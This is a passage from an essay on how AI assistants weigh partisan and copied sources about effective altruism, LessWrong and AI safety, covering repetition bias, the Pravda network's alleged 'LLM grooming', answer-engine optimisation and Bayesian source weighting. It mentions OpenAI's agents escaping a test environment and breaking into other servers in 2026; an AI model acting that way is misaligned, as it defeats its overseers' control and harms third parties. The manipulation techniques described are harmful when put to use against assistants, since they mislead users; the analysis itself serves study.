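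Repetition overturned this ranking. When the researchers showed the social media user's table twice, preferences shifted by 30 points on average, and all 13 models favoured it over the government's. When they instead named two users above a single table, preferences shifted by only 6 points, so the models were responding to repeated text rather than to the number of sources. Telling the models to ignore repetition helped but usually wasn't enough. Retraining Gemma and adding a prompt about credibility reduced the effect by more than three-quarters.

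If the same holds for ordinary web pages, an assistant that retrieves both RationalWiki's article on LessWrong and a mirror of it may give the article too much influence. A LessWrong post and its copy on GreaterWrong would have the same advantage. But tables of invented facts differ greatly from an argument about cults. Most of the tests also forced the models to pick a side, whereas an assistant can report both.

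*In Agents We Trust, but Who Do Agents Trust?* (Khan, Amani and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 models on real news coverage of 3,855 events. For each event, the models chose among three articles, one each from a left-leaning, a centrist and a right-leaning outlet. The researchers hid the outlets' names, showed them, or swapped them between articles. Most of the larger models favoured left-leaning and centrist outlets, and swapping the names noticeably changed which articles they chose. The models still chose right-leaning stories when these carried a left-leaning or centrist outlet's name. Telling the models not to favour any outlet did little to reduce the preference and sometimes strengthened it.

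The effect of a source's label also depends on the topic. In a separate test with matched content, models chose papers labelled *New England Journal of Medicine* 96% of the time when the topic was medicine and 19% when it was computer vision. A LessWrong label might therefore help a page about AI alignment and hurt one about charity. *Source framing triggers systematic evaluation bias in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that two other kinds of label also biased models: the author's nationality and a statement that another model had written the text.

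Training presumably creates these preferences, as it did with the reliability cues in Krasheninnikov and colleagues' experiment, but simple frequency doesn't explain them. Khan and colleagues searched ten training corpora for outlets' names near the phrase "journalistic standards". Fox News often appeared near it but ranked low, while CNN and the BBC appeared near it less often and ranked high.

### Data voids and the Pravda network

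A data void is a question on which few good pages exist, so a search returns whatever there is. The best-known dispute about data voids and chatbots concerns the Pravda network, a group of about 150 websites that republish content from Russian state media and pro-Kremlin influencers. It published 3.6 million articles in 2024, although few people seem to read them. Axios' *Russian disinformation floods AI chatbots, study finds* (2025) quotes the American Sunlight Project's warning about "LLM grooming", the practice of flooding the web with text to influence language models.

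In March 2025, NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites, reported testing ten chatbots on 15 false stories from the network. According to The Decoder, the chatbots repeated the false story in 33.5% of answers, debunked it in 48.2% and did neither in 18.2%.

*LLMs grooming or data voids?*, a study in the Harvard Kennedy School's *Misinformation Review*, found a much lower figure that April. Its researchers put 13 prompts to ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Grok from Manchester and Bern, four times in each city. Of the 416 answers, 21 (5%) supported a false claim and 34 (8%) cited a Pravda site. Only four did both. The citations appeared in answers to narrow prompts, including NewsGuard's and some that closely followed Pravda stories about biological laboratories. The researchers concluded that data voids explain the results better than grooming does. They also criticized NewsGuard for not publishing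 all its prompts and for including in its count some answers that had flagged a claim as disinformation.

The two percentages aren't directly comparable. The academic study tested only four of NewsGuard's ten chatbots and took only five of its 13 prompts from NewsGuard's report, and developers had had several weeks to react to it. The study does show that the headline figure depends heavily on how obscure the questions are. Its case against grooming is weaker. A propagandist can create the only pages on an invented story, so data voids may be what grooming exploits, and the researchers accept that voids can be artificial. Text absorbed in training also wouldn't necessarily produce a citation. Gemini supported false claims most often (13.5% of its answers), yet nearly all the Pravda citations came from Copilot.

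Neither test separated search from training, but developers have drawn conclusions about training from them. *TildeOpen LLM* (2026), which describes a multilingual model, cites NewsGuard's result among the reasons for removing the Pravda network from the model's training data. Removing it may be sensible, but it wouldn't stop an assistant from finding the same sites through search. DFRLab's *Russia-linked Pravda network cited on Wikipedia, LLMs, and X* documents Wikipedia contributors using Pravda sites as sources, so the network's content can also reach assistants through a more reputable site.

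These movements have also had data voids, without any state behind them. LessWrong created one by banning discussion of Roko's basilisk. Lawfare describes how propagandists fill a void by repeating specific terms across many sites. Distinctive vocabulary can have a similar effect without propagandists, since a search for "TESCREAL", a word used by critics, will mostly find people who accept it. An audit should therefore ask each question in both neutral and loaded words, as *SWARM* (2026) did when it collected search results on 20 Russian propaganda narratives in nine languages.

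### Writing pages for assistants to cite

Sympathizers have noticed that they, too, can fill gaps in search results. *Answer Engine Optimisation*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, reports a one-hour exercise from January 2026. Two members asked ChatGPT, Gemini and Grok six questions about doing good and scored each answer from 1 to 5 for agreement with evidence-based charity recommendations. The average score was 4.3 for "what are the best charities in the world", 2.2 for the best non-profits in Africa and 1.3 for "how can i help animals". Answers to the last question were mostly about pets and wildlife, with almost nothing on farmed animals. When the testers asked about this omission, all three assistants gave figures on the scale of farming and cited sources close to the movement.

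The testers admit that their scoring was biased, because they gave more points for references to effective altruism. The exercise therefore measures the movement's visibility better than accuracy, and it doesn't test how assistants describe the movement. Its most useful observation is that one ChatGPT answer, about the most impactful charities, relied largely on a blog post from a website of doubtful quality. The testers thought the page's plain-English address and clear headings had made it easier for ChatGPT to find.

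The post suggests that charities write pages with titles such as "How can I help more animals?" Unlike the Pravda network, the charities would write under their own names, and the proposal is public. *LLMs grooming or data voids?* also recommends filling gaps with reliable material. But a charity that writes a page about itself titled "the best charities for Africa" is still promoting itself, and an assistant may not tell users who wrote the page.

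Chen and Koudas's results suggest that only part of the advice would work. Across websites, pages with an FAQ section got 18% more citations, but the advantage disappeared among pages on the same site. With ChatGPT, a paragraph that closely matched the question helped, but a matching title didn't, apparently because ChatGPT rewrites the question before searching. Critics could also write a closely matching paragraph on whether effective altruism is a cult.

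## How to weigh sources that are partisan or copy one another

When the same accusation against LessWrong appears in a RationalWiki article, three newspapers and a critic's book, a reader has to decide how far to believe it, and so does the developer of an assistant that fetches all five. Many of the people who know these movements well have taken a side, so throwing out every partisan source would leave very little. Probability theory suggests how to learn from partisan sources without taking them at face value.

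### Concessions and admissions

A report is evidence for a claim to the extent that its author was more likely to make it if the claim is true than if it is false. In terms of odds,

odds after = odds before × P(report | claim true) / P(report | claim false).

The likelihood ratio is the probability that an author would make a claim if it were true, divided by the probability that the author would make it if it were false. Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, uses this ratio to examine how a layperson should choose between experts who disagree. If the ratio is 1, the author was equally likely to make the claim whether or not it was true, so the report is no evidence either for or against it.

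One example is the claim that a charity popular with effective altruists has saved as many lives as it reports. The percentages in this table are invented.

| Who | Verdict on the charity's figure | Chance of this verdict if the figure is right | If it is wrong | Effect on the odds that it is right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hostile critic | Right | 30% | 2% | × 15 |
| Hostile critic | Wrong | 70% | 98% | ÷ 1.4 |
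| Member | Right | 95% | 70% | × 1.4 |
| Member | Wrong | 5% | 30% | ÷ 6 |

A movement's critics and members usually say what suits their side, so a critic's condemnation or a member's praise is very weak evidence. A critic's concession or a member's admission is much stronger evidence, because neither person would be likely to say such a thing if it were false.

An unexpected recommendation from a biased adviser can warn a leader of dangers in a way that a neutral adviser's cannot, as Myers (1998) explains in *When biased advice is a good thing*. The political scientist Randall Calvert built this idea into a model of political advice in 1985. Voters seem to reason similarly. Knight and Chiang found that a left-leaning newspaper's endorsement of a Democrat influenced voters less than one from a neutral or right-leaning paper. According to The Brown Daily Herald's *surprising endorsements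 affect election study shows* (2008), expected endorsements changed voters' preferences by less than 1% and surprising ones by up to 3%. This is evidence of how people treat biased sources, but it doesn't establish whether the newspapers were right.

On this reasoning, Yudkowsky's own remark about "the actual plot" is stronger evidence of his priorities than a critic's paraphrase of it. Ozy Brennan's acknowledgment that the TESCREAL label picks out something real also deserves extra weight. David Gerard's early praise of LessWrong's posts deserves less than it might seem to, because he was not yet hostile when he wrote it. People's motives can also be more complicated than the labels "member" and "critic" suggest. Members may admit to a fault to win an internal argument, and if their community admires self-criticism, they may confess to faults it doesn't have. Critics may concede a small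 point to look fair.

Many accusations reach readers second-hand. *A defense of Columbo* (2010), an introduction to probability in forensics, deals with this through a "lie factor", λ. This is the chance that a witness reports evidence that doesn't exist, divided by the chance that the witness reports evidence that does. Suppose some document would exist 90% of the time if an accusation were true and 1% of the time if it were false. Seeing the document multiplies the odds by 90. Hearing about it from a witness whose λ is 0.1 multiplies them by only

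(0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1) / (0.01 + 0.1 × 0.99) ≈ 8.3.

A report from this witness can multiply the odds by at most 1/λ, which is 10, however damning the evidence. Honest mistakes raise λ just as lies do, so a careless supporter of a movement can be as unreliable a witness as a dishonest opponent.

### When a second source adds nothing

Goldman imagines a guru whose followers believe whatever the guru believes. A thousand followers add nothing to the guru's word, as the likelihood ratio for two sources shows:

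combined ratio = P(X | true) / P(X | false) × P(Y | X, true) / P(Y | X, false).

Here X means that the first source asserts the claim, and Y means that the second source does. A blind follower always repeats the guru, so the second fraction is 1. It is also 1 for someone who repeats the guru only 40% of the time, provided the rate is the same for true and false claims. The second source adds support only if its author was more likely to repeat the claim if it was true than if it was false. A reporter who calls the people involved, and drops the story if it turns out to be wrong, meets that condition. A mirror site doesn't, and the writers who reported one person's nightmares about Roko's basilisk as several readers' nervous breakdowns probably didn't either.

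The philosopher Jennifer Lackey objects that copiers provide some extra support if they first check the answer or make sure its author is reliable. Someone who copies blindly is irrational and deserves little weight for that reason alone, so Lackey sees no need for a special rule about dependence. Barnett, in *Belief Dependence*, replies with an example in which nobody copies or is irrational. One person judges a chicken's sex from its head movements and says it is female. Millions of others judge from its strut and say it is male. Both methods are 90% reliable, and everyone applies them perfectly. The millions do not outvote the one, because anyone who knew the first strut-watcher's answer could have predicted the rest. On Barnett's account, agreement that is certain in advance counts as one opinion.

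Barnett's example matters more for these movements than the guru example. Journalists who have never read one another may all have learned about LessWrong from the same two critics, and hundreds of rationalists may defend it with arguments they learned from the same essays. A reader who searched only for copied sentences would miss these shared sources.

### Counting partly dependent sources

Most sources are neither clones nor strangers. The correction that an audit needs for similar answers also works here, and gives the effective number of sources, meaning how many independent ones they are worth:

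effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ),

where n is the number of sources and ρ is the correlation between their errors. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, derive it from the variance of an average. If each source's error has variance σ² and every pair has correlation ρ, the average of n sources has variance σ²[1 + (n − 1)ρ]/n. The average of k independent sources has variance σ²/k. Setting the two equal and solving for k gives the formula.

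Twenty articles with a correlation of 0.9 are therefore worth 20/18.1, or about 1.1 independent articles. If each would double the odds on its own, together they multiply the odds by 2^1.105, or about 2.15. A reader who took them for independent would multiply the odds by 2^20, or about a million. More articles would add little evidence, because the effective number can't exceed one divided by the correlation, which is about 1.11 here.

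| Correlation between 20 articles | Effective number | Factor if each alone doubles the odds |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 | 1,048,576 |
| 0.05 | 10.3 | about 1,220 |
| 0.2 | 4.2 | 18 |
| 0.5 | 1.9 | 3.7 |
| 0.9 | 1.1 | 2.15 |

The factors in the last column are exact only under strict assumptions. Each source must supply a measurement, such as a score for how strong the evidence looks, rather than a yes or no. The scores must jointly follow a normal distribution, with the same variance for every source and the same correlation for every pair. Whether the claim is true may affect only their average. The logarithm of the combined likelihood ratio is then the sum of the separate logarithms divided by 1 + (n − 1)ρ, which gives the factors in the table. Clemen and Winkler (1985), in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*, thought that normal errors should often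 be a reasonable approximation.

For articles that only assert a claim, the formula can greatly overstate the evidence. Suppose there is a 20% chance that all 20 articles copied a single source, and otherwise they are independent. Each article has a 60% chance of asserting the claim if the claim is true and a 30% chance if it is false. The correlation is 0.2, so the table gives a factor of 18. But if all 20 assert the claim, the correct factor is almost exactly 2, because 20 independent articles would hardly ever all agree, so their agreement suggests that they copied.

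Researchers have measured this kind of dependence in language models that act as judges. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven families classify 1,000 pairs of sentences that 100 people had labelled. The nine models were equivalent to about 2.2 independent judges. When they all agreed, they were right 90.9% of the time, whereas independent judges of the same ability would have been right 99.99% of the time. *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?* (2026) found that 32 models were equivalent to only about two independent judges. Hossain and colleagues found an error correlation of 0.56 among three leading models from different companies, so separate ownership doesn't guarantee independence.

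Nobody appears to have measured the correlation between articles about effective altruism or LessWrong. The 0.9 in the example is an illustration, and estimating the real figure would require a set of claims that researchers had already checked as true or false.

### Rules for choosing whom to believe

Counting sources is the simplest rule and the easiest to exploit, since anyone can add copies. The open models that came to favour a social media user's table when it appeared twice made roughly the mistake of counting a copy as a second source.

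Trusting insiders makes some sense because they know the most, but they may share a bias. Goldman points out that if a whole field has the same bias, it is hard to know how much weight to give its agreement. Goldman also cites a 1999 study of research on cancer drugs, which found that 38% of studies sponsored by nonprofits reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those sponsored by drug companies. Companies may have backed the more promising drugs, so bias may not explain the whole gap. The same caution applies to an effective altruist's estimate of how much good the movement does and to a professional critic's estimate of how much harm it does.

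Truth-discovery algorithms try to work out which sources are reliable from the pattern of agreement:

1. Give every source the same weight.
2. For each disputed fact, accept the answer with the most weight behind it.
3. Score each source by how often it gave the accepted answer.
4. Use the scores as new weights, and repeat until they settle.

Sources can be scored by how often they agree with the majority, and their votes then weighted by those scores. This can work well if the sources err independently, but it fails when they copy one another. Suppose a wiki and two mirrors give the same answers on ten facts, four of them wrong, and two reporters working separately get all ten right. The wiki and its mirrors win every vote, so they score 100% in the first round, the reporters score 60%, and the copies have even more weight in the second round. In Kohli's tests, the best-known algorithm of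 this type and a simpler method that weighted judges by accuracy closed at most 11% of the gap between the panel's accuracy and that of independent judges, even when they could use the correct answers.

Shared mistakes are better evidence of copying than shared facts. Two careful sources will agree on many true facts independently, but they are unlikely to invent the same false story, such as a nervous breakdown. Hossain and colleagues recommend using a small set of trusted examples to find out how accurate the judges are and which errors they share. For a disputed movement, these examples could be dates, donations and court verdicts that anyone can check. Predictions are also useful, because a claim that only experts could assess at first may later become easy for everyone to check. Andrew Ng's 2015 remark about overpopulation on Mars looks worse since the break-in by OpenAI's agents in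 2026, although one incident can't settle whether AI threatens human survival.

A cautious reader who knows nothing about how sources are correlated might ignore most of them. De Oliveira, Ishii and Lin (2021), in *Robust Aggregation of Correlated Information*, looked for the strategy that does best in the worst case. When there are two possible actions and two possible truths, that strategy is to follow the single best source. With more choices, the best strategy can use different sources for different parts of the problem. In their example, doctors have one treatment for Covid and another for flu. A cough is the better sign of Covid and a fever the better sign of flu. If the doctors decide on both treatments from a single symptom, they can guarantee a benefit of 15 points. If they use the cough to decide on the Covid treatment and the fever to decide on the flu treatment, they can guarantee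 17, however the symptoms are correlated. The strategy guards only against the worst case, and it assumes that the doctors know how reliable each symptom is. Readers of RationalWiki and LessWrong don't know this about their sources, but they can still ask which source is better placed to answer each question.

### Wikipedia's preference for independent sources

The theory of testimony supports Wikipedia's rule in favour of independent, reliable sources. A newspaper with nothing to gain is less likely than a sworn enemy of the accused to print a false accusation, and a newspaper that checks its stories is more likely to print a true accusation than a false one. The rule is also practical for Wikipedia's editors, who are mostly anonymous and often disagree about who is right. A critic and an admirer of LessWrong can both apply a rule that excludes RationalWiki and most of LessWrong.

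The rule requires sources to be independent of the subject but not of one another. Twenty newspapers could have no connection with LessWrong and still have coverage that correlates at 0.9. The due weight rule makes this problem worse, because each repetition makes a view look more prominent. The rules also exclude some of the best evidence, since a damaging admission on a group's own forum is seldom uncontroversial enough for editors to cite unless a journalist reports it.

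Sanger's more basic objection, in *Revive the original neutrality policy*, is that people with different worldviews disagree about which sources are reliable. Sanger argues that editors who rate sources before considering neutrality "inevitably make the entire encyclopedia biased". Sanger thinks Wikipedia's ratings favour a "globalist, academic, secular, and progressive" outlook, and wants to restore the 2002 policy, which barred articles from taking sides. One of Sanger's examples is the theory that Covid escaped from a laboratory. Editors at first refused to mention it or called it a conspiracy theory, while scientists were coming to take it more seriously.

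This objection is partly right. *Interpretive Blindness* (2021) describes how prior beliefs about a source's reliability can prevent people from correcting their errors. Someone who has already decided that a source is unreliable will also dismiss the reports that would have shown it to be right. As a remedy, the paper discusses treating the reliability rating as a hypothesis and testing it by the source's consistency, its success at prediction and its agreement with other sources.

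But Sanger's alternative also requires someone to decide first whose views are significant. Sanger accepts that an encyclopedia cannot include every view, because "there are many cranks in the world". He complains that Wikipedia takes sides regardless of how common a view is among the public, but popularity is weak evidence of truth when people take their opinions from the same leaders. Popularity would also be an odd standard for effective altruism or AI safety, which most people know little about. Ratings are hard to avoid, so it matters more whether editors base them on evidence and stay willing to change them.

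### The Anti-Defamation League decision

A dispute in 2024 shows how such a rating works. The Anti-Defamation League (ADL) is an American Jewish organization that campaigns against antisemitism and publishes counts of antisemitic incidents. After a long discussion, Wikipedia's editors decided that it was "generally unreliable" on the Israeli–Palestinian conflict. The Signpost printed the statement in which three editors summed up the result. They called the ADL an activist and biased source, but added that bias alone did not disqualify it. They then divided its work:

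- On the conflict, and on whether pro-Palestinian activists are antisemitic, it was generally unreliable.
- On antisemitism unconnected with Israel or Zionism, it was roughly reliable.
- Its database of hate symbols was reliable for a symbol's existence and for simple facts, but not for its history.
- Editors could still cite its opinions if they attributed them.

This is much better than a single verdict on the whole organization because it separates facts from opinions, and separates the topics on which the ADL campaigns most heavily from those on which its expertise is less disputed. Editors also pointed to evidence others could check, such as a change in the ADL's counting method that added many protests to its totals, and poor editorial oversight of the symbol database.

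Sanger, who reports Jewish complaints that Wikipedia blacklists the ADL, has a stronger case where editors also held the ADL's definition of antisemitism against it. An unusual definition doesn't show that an organization gets its facts wrong, since two people can agree on every word chanted at a protest and still disagree about whether the protest was antisemitic. The summary reflects this difficulty, describing many of the ADL's statements as "inherently opinion".

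The ADL's chief executive, Jonathan Greenblatt, replied that "we need to listen to Jewish groups to explain what antisemitism is", and 43 Jewish organizations signed a letter of protest. The argument is persuasive about what Jews experience, which they know better than anyone else, but less persuasive about what the protesters believe, because the protesters also describe their own beliefs. Treating every group's description of itself as authoritative would leave the dispute unresolved.

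### What a group knows best about itself

Whether a movement should be treated as an authority on itself depends on the kind of claim. Most claims about a movement concern what it teaches, what it does, who and how many belong to it, or how important it is. The Church of Scientology is a hard test of these distinctions because few organizations have worked harder to control what others write about them.

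Wikipedia's editors had argued since at least 2005 about whether to call Scientology a cult or a religion. In 2007, a tool that matched anonymous edits to computer networks showed that someone on the church's network had removed criticism from articles. In May 2009, the Arbitration Committee voted 10 to 1 to block all the church's networks from editing, though individuals could apply for an exemption. It also banned many of the church's critics and found that both sides had "gamed policy". The block on the church's networks, which lasted until January 2022, did not settle whom to believe. An organization that should not write its own article may still be the best source for part of it.

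The Church of Scientology is the authority on what it publicly teaches, and a critic who attributes a belief to Scientologists should be able to find it in the church's own texts. But the church reserves some teachings for members who have gone through long and expensive training, so its public account is incomplete even if it is accurate. Leaked documents and former members can fill the gap. Effective altruism has a milder version of this problem, because introductions that used poverty as the example did not always reflect what their writers cared about most.

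The Church of Scientology's admissions of wrongdoing deserve a great deal of weight, and its denials deserve little. A spokeswoman denied that there was an organized campaign to manipulate Wikipedia, but she would probably have denied it even if there had been one. A pro-Scientology editor admitted to using the church's computers and promised to continue, which is far better evidence, though only of what that editor did. The network records were independent of both sides, but the tool's creator pointed out that they showed only that an editor had access to the network, not that the editor worked for the church.

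A group has an incentive to count its members generously when it wants to look large, and strictly when one of them is disgraced. Its critics have the opposite incentives, so they may dismiss the movement as tiny before a scandal and afterwards treat anyone who once attended a meeting as typical. What effective altruists wrote about Sam Bankman-Fried before November 2022 is therefore better evidence of his place in the movement than anything either side wrote later.

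Insiders and dedicated critics are both poor judges of a movement's importance, because both have devoted years to it in the belief that it matters. Press coverage is a better guide, but it tends to favor what makes a good story. For example, it overstates the place of Roko's basilisk among LessWrong's contributions to thought.

### A weighting for each kind of claim

The weights below follow from these cases. Within each row, sources that copied one another or relied on the same informant should count roughly as one source.

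| Kind of claim | Most weight | Least weight | Most informative surprise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doctrine | The group's core texts and what leaders tell members | Critics' summaries without quotations | Internal texts that contradict public ones |
| Conduct | Court records, data and separate investigations | The group's denials and its enemies' routine charges | A member's admission or a critic's concession |
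| Membership | Surveys with a known method, and records from before any scandal | Disavowals and guilt by association afterwards | A group that claims an embarrassing member |
| Importance | Outsiders in several fields who formed their views separately | The group and its full-time critics | A critic who credits the group with a real achievement |

For AI safety, this means using the researchers' definition of alignment without relying on their claims about how much their work has reduced the danger. LessWrong's own survey, despite its limits, is the best available count of neoreactionaries on the site.

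The scheme is weakest for the most disputed words, because they don't belong to a single row. "Cult" is pejorative, and it may refer to a group's doctrine, to how it treats people who leave, or to both. If an editor files the word under doctrine, the most weight goes to rationalists' own account, which will say that they value dissent, whereas filing it under conduct gives more weight to former members and reporters. The choice of row could decide the answer before anyone has looked at the evidence, which is Sanger's objection applied to claims instead of sources.

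An editor can reduce the problem by breaking the word "cult" into questions that evidence could settle, such as whether leaders punish disagreement or members cut off their families, and weighing the sources for each. Two people who agree on the answers might still disagree about whether to call the group a cult. Better source weighting would not settle that, because their disagreement is not about anything a source could report.

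## What a fair description of a disputed movement would be

A chatbot that describes the rationalists has to choose its words even when the evidence can't settle which words are fair. People who call a description unfair mostly appeal to one of five standards: it should be accurate, treat comparable groups equally, keep praise and criticism in proportion, be recognizable to members, and attribute judgments to the people who make them.

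### Five standards and how to test them

An accurate description contains no false statements and leaves no false impression. A fact-checker can catch false statements, but testing for false impressions requires readers who know nothing about the subject. After reading the description, they can be asked, for example, what effective altruists spend their money on. A description that mentioned only AI and FTX could pass the fact check, but its readers probably wouldn't realize that effective altruists also fund malaria nets.

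Equal treatment means using the same words for the same facts, whichever group they concern. Swapping the groups' names in a description is one way to test this. If a model writes about the "followers" of effective altruism but the "supporters" of microfinance, the two groups should differ in a way that justifies the different words.

A fair description should give each point space according to its importance and the evidence for it, rather than aim for half praise and half criticism. A long, careful account of the same movement is a reasonable baseline, because a tester can measure how much of it covers each subject.

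A description is recognizable if members would accept it as an account of what they believe and why. In 2011 the economist Bryan Caplan proposed a strict version of this standard, the Ideological Turing Test, which writers pass if readers can't tell their statement of an opponent's view from a real believer's. Members' approval matters only for how a description presents their beliefs, not what they did.

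A reader can test attribution by underlining every word that praises or blames and asking whose judgment it is. "Critics say" is too vague, since it could mean two bloggers or most economists. Attributing a fact can also mislead. For example, "Critics say Bankman-Fried committed fraud" presents a jury's verdict as an opinion.

The standards can conflict. Yudkowsky's remark about "the actual plot" is good evidence that some leading figures ranked AI far above poverty relief, but a member who joined to pay for malaria nets would not recognize the movement in it. If a short answer follows the attribution standard and properly introduces a critic, it may have little room left to describe the movement. Giving two groups equal space for their scandals would be unfair to the one with fewer. Accuracy should usually take priority, because the other standards are worth little in a false description.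 But accuracy seldom settles the argument, because an answer can't include every true statement.

### The FTX fraud in a two-sentence answer

Suppose a user asks for two sentences on effective altruism. This invented answer is slanted, though most of it would survive a fact check:

> Effective altruism is a Silicon Valley ideology whose followers claim to do good by calculation. It is best known for its favourite son, the crypto fraudster Sam Bankman-Fried, and many regard it as a cult that cares more about imaginary future people than about the living poor.

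This one is fairer:

> Effective altruism is a mostly British and American movement whose members try to work out how to do the most good with their money and time. They mainly support work on global health, animal welfare and threats to humanity's survival. Critics on the left object that the movement relieves poverty without changing its causes. In 2023 a jury convicted Sam Bankman-Fried, one of the movement's biggest donors, of fraud.

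| Slanted wording | Change | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| "Silicon Valley ideology" | "a movement, mostly British and American" | The charities that adopted the name were British, and "ideology" is an unattributed judgment |
| "followers claim to do good by calculation" | "members try to work out how to do the most good" | "Claim" hints at insincerity, while "try" describes the aim without vouching for the result |
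| No mention of what members support | Three main causes | Without them, a reader would not learn what the movement does |
| "best known for its favourite son, the crypto fraudster" | "a jury convicted one of its biggest donors" | The verdict is a fact with a source; "favourite son" suggests that the movement approved of the crime |
| "many regard it as a cult" | Omitted | The charge needs a named source and some evidence, and two sentences have room for neither |
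| "cares more about imaginary future people" | The critics' argument about the causes of poverty | The original is a caricature of longtermism, which many members don't hold |

The fraud takes up 13 of the 47 words in the slanted answer (28%) and 14 of the 69 in the fairer one (20%). If a good 1,000-word account would spend 150 words on it, a proportional share of the fairer answer would be about ten words. That is enough for "a jury convicted one of its biggest donors of fraud" but not for the donor's name or the date. The fairer answer goes slightly over that share so that the reader can look up the case.

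An effective altruist might object to any mention of the fraud in so short an answer. Bankman-Fried also gave tens of millions of dollars to Democratic candidates and groups, and nobody would name him in a two-sentence description of the Democratic Party. That is a good use of the equal-treatment test, but the cases differ because the party is vastly larger and he had gone into finance to give money away, as the movement had encouraged people to do. A critic might object instead that the answer doesn't connect the fraud with the movement's principles. Adherents and critics dispute that connection, so the answer leaves it open. An answer that left out the fraud, as one of the encyclopedia entries written from memory did, would be slanted too.

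### When to use the word "cult"

How a model should treat the word "cult" depends on the question. In a short answer to "What is LessWrong?", the word would take up space needed to describe the site. But if a user asks whether rationalists are a cult, the model should discuss the charge.

A fair answer can attribute the cult charge to the people who make it. The religious scholar Greg Epstein told the *New York Times* that the community would not have to be much more cult-like to count as a cult, and some current and former members have called aspects of it cult-like. The answer should also say that other members reject the label, but their objection doesn't settle the matter, because "cult" is a judgment about the group rather than one of its beliefs. Applying the same standard to other groups is a more useful check. Many rationalists around San Francisco share houses, and many think their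 community could help save humanity from extinction. Anyone who counts those as signs of a cult should count them the same way in a monastery or a revolutionary party.

A language model could easily apply the label to the wrong group. The Associated Press and others have used it for the Zizians, the splinter group. Anna Salamon, who directs the rationalist Center for Applied Rationality, compared the Zizians' beliefs to those of a doomsday cult. An answer that used these judgments as evidence about LessWrong would be inaccurate and would attribute to Salamon an opinion she didn't express.

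### Were the Zizians rationalists?

Wikipedia's article on the Zizians has opened by calling them "an informal group of rationalists with anarchist and vegan beliefs". A LessWrong user complained that this wording treats rationalism as the group's identity and anarchism as only a belief. The user also objected that the word "rationalists" linked to the article about the whole community, and thought it would be equally valid to call the Zizians anarchist vegans who had met through the rationalist community.

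Neither version is plainly false. The Zizians formed around the Bay Area rationalist community, took up some of its ideas and rejected others, and then fell out with its organizations. "Rationalist" can refer to a way of thinking, membership of a social circle or what people call themselves, and the Zizians may be rationalists in one sense and not another. But the proposed alternative only shifts the problem to vegans and anarchists, who could make the same complaint.

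A better opening would be "The Zizians are a small group that split from the Bay Area rationalist community and hold anarchist and vegan views." This names the community the group left, just as writers usually name the church a breakaway sect left. It also keeps the connection to the rationalists, which some of them would understandably prefer to omit. Wikipedia's article on the wider community already calls the Zizians a splinter group. A fair account would apply the same standards to the Zizians themselves, saying that police suspected them of involvement in killings rather than calling them killers.

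### Describing AI safety to a legislator

A legislator who asks what AI safety is may vote on the answer, so mistakes matter more here. Balance is also harder to judge. An answer that says "some experts fear catastrophe and others call it hype" sounds fair, but it leaves out evidence that has changed. A fairer version might read:

> AI safety researchers study how to prevent accidents, misuse and loss of human control over AI systems. In 2026 OpenAI's agents escaped a test environment and broke into other organizations' servers, but experts still disagree about how likely a catastrophe is and what the law should require.

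Researchers in the field would probably recognize their work in the first sentence, but might not recognize it in "a movement that fears a robot takeover". The second sentence gives the legislator a fact to weigh without recommending a vote. A longer answer should add that effective altruist donors have funded much of the field, because a legislator would want to know who pays for advice. It should also give the same information about the other side, including the AI companies that would bear the cost of regulation, because naming only one side's funders would be misleading even if accurate.

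### Does slant wrong the movement?

Researchers on AI bias use the term "representational harm" for damage a system does through how it portrays a group, for example by demeaning it. The philosopher Miranda Fricker coined the related term "epistemic injustice" for wrongs done to people as sources of knowledge. *Epistemic Injustice in Generative AI* (Kay, Kasirzadeh and Mohamed, 2024) applies this idea to language models. The paper illustrates it with Flint, Michigan, where residents reported foul, discoloured tap water after the city switched its supply to the polluted Flint River. Officials dismissed their complaints until academic tests found dangerous levels of lead.

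Fricker divides the injustice into two kinds:

- Testimonial injustice occurs when listeners give someone too little credibility because of prejudice about who the speaker is.
- Hermeneutical injustice occurs when people can't make an experience understood because their society lacks the concepts for it.

Kay and colleagues argue that models can amplify the first kind by repeating prejudices from their training data to a very large audience, which may trust the model more than the people it describes. The argument could also apply to these movements. If an official believed AI safety researchers were cranks because a model had described them that way, and therefore ignored a researcher's accurate warning, the result would resemble what happened in Flint.

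But the prejudice Fricker describes is against groups with less social power. Effective altruists and rationalists chose their movements, can leave them, and have had support from some of the richest people in technology. The second kind of injustice fits them even less well, because few communities have coined so many terms for their own experience. Kay and colleagues expect models to reproduce the voices most common online, which may even favour the movements, because their own forums contain far more text than RationalWiki.

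Critics also deserve a hearing, and some fit Fricker's account better than the movements do. Women in the San Francisco Bay Area have described a culture of sexual misconduct among some effective altruists. A developer who trained a model to discount criticism of effective altruism could do these women the injustice that Fricker describes.

The argument that hostile slant is an injustice to the movements is therefore weak, though it is stronger for individual members whom a model wrongly associates with fraud or violence. A better argument is that slant harms the reader. Fricker holds that unfair disbelief also harms everyone who could have used the information. A user who asks about AI safety and gets a caricature is worse off, however rich the movement's donors are, and the same is true of a user who gets a flattering account.

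### Is neutrality possible?

Fisher, Appel and colleagues (2025) argue in *Political Neutrality in AI Is Impossible* that neutrality is unattainable because a moderate position is still a position, saying nothing helps whichever side is already stronger, and nobody can fully check a developer's intentions or foresee an answer's effects. The point about moderation also applies to disputed movements, since "cult-like" lies between "cult" and "not a cult" but is still a judgment.

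The philosopher John Rawls distinguished neutrality of procedure, aim and effect, and *Embracing Contradiction* (2025) reports his view that neutrality of effect is impossible. It would also be undesirable, because a truthful mention of the FTX fraud lowers most readers' opinion of effective altruism, and an answer with no effect on that opinion would have to leave out the fraud. Neutrality of aim is more realistic, because a developer can at least avoid trying to make people like or dislike a movement.

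Fisher and colleagues propose eight ways to approximate neutrality and rate each on utility, safety, clarity, fairness and user agency. The second column applies each approach to the question "Is effective altruism a cult?"

| Technique | What the user gets | Rated weak on |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal | No answer | Utility, user agency |
| Avoidance | Related facts, such as when the movement began | Clarity, user agency |
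| Reasonable pluralism | All the reasonable views | Safety, clarity |
| Output transparency | One view, with a label describing its bias | Safety, fairness |
| Uniform neutrality | About the same answer as every other user | User agency |
| Reflective neutrality | An answer that shares the user's own bias | Safety, fairness |
| System transparency | An answer from a system with a published account of its biases | Safety, fairness |
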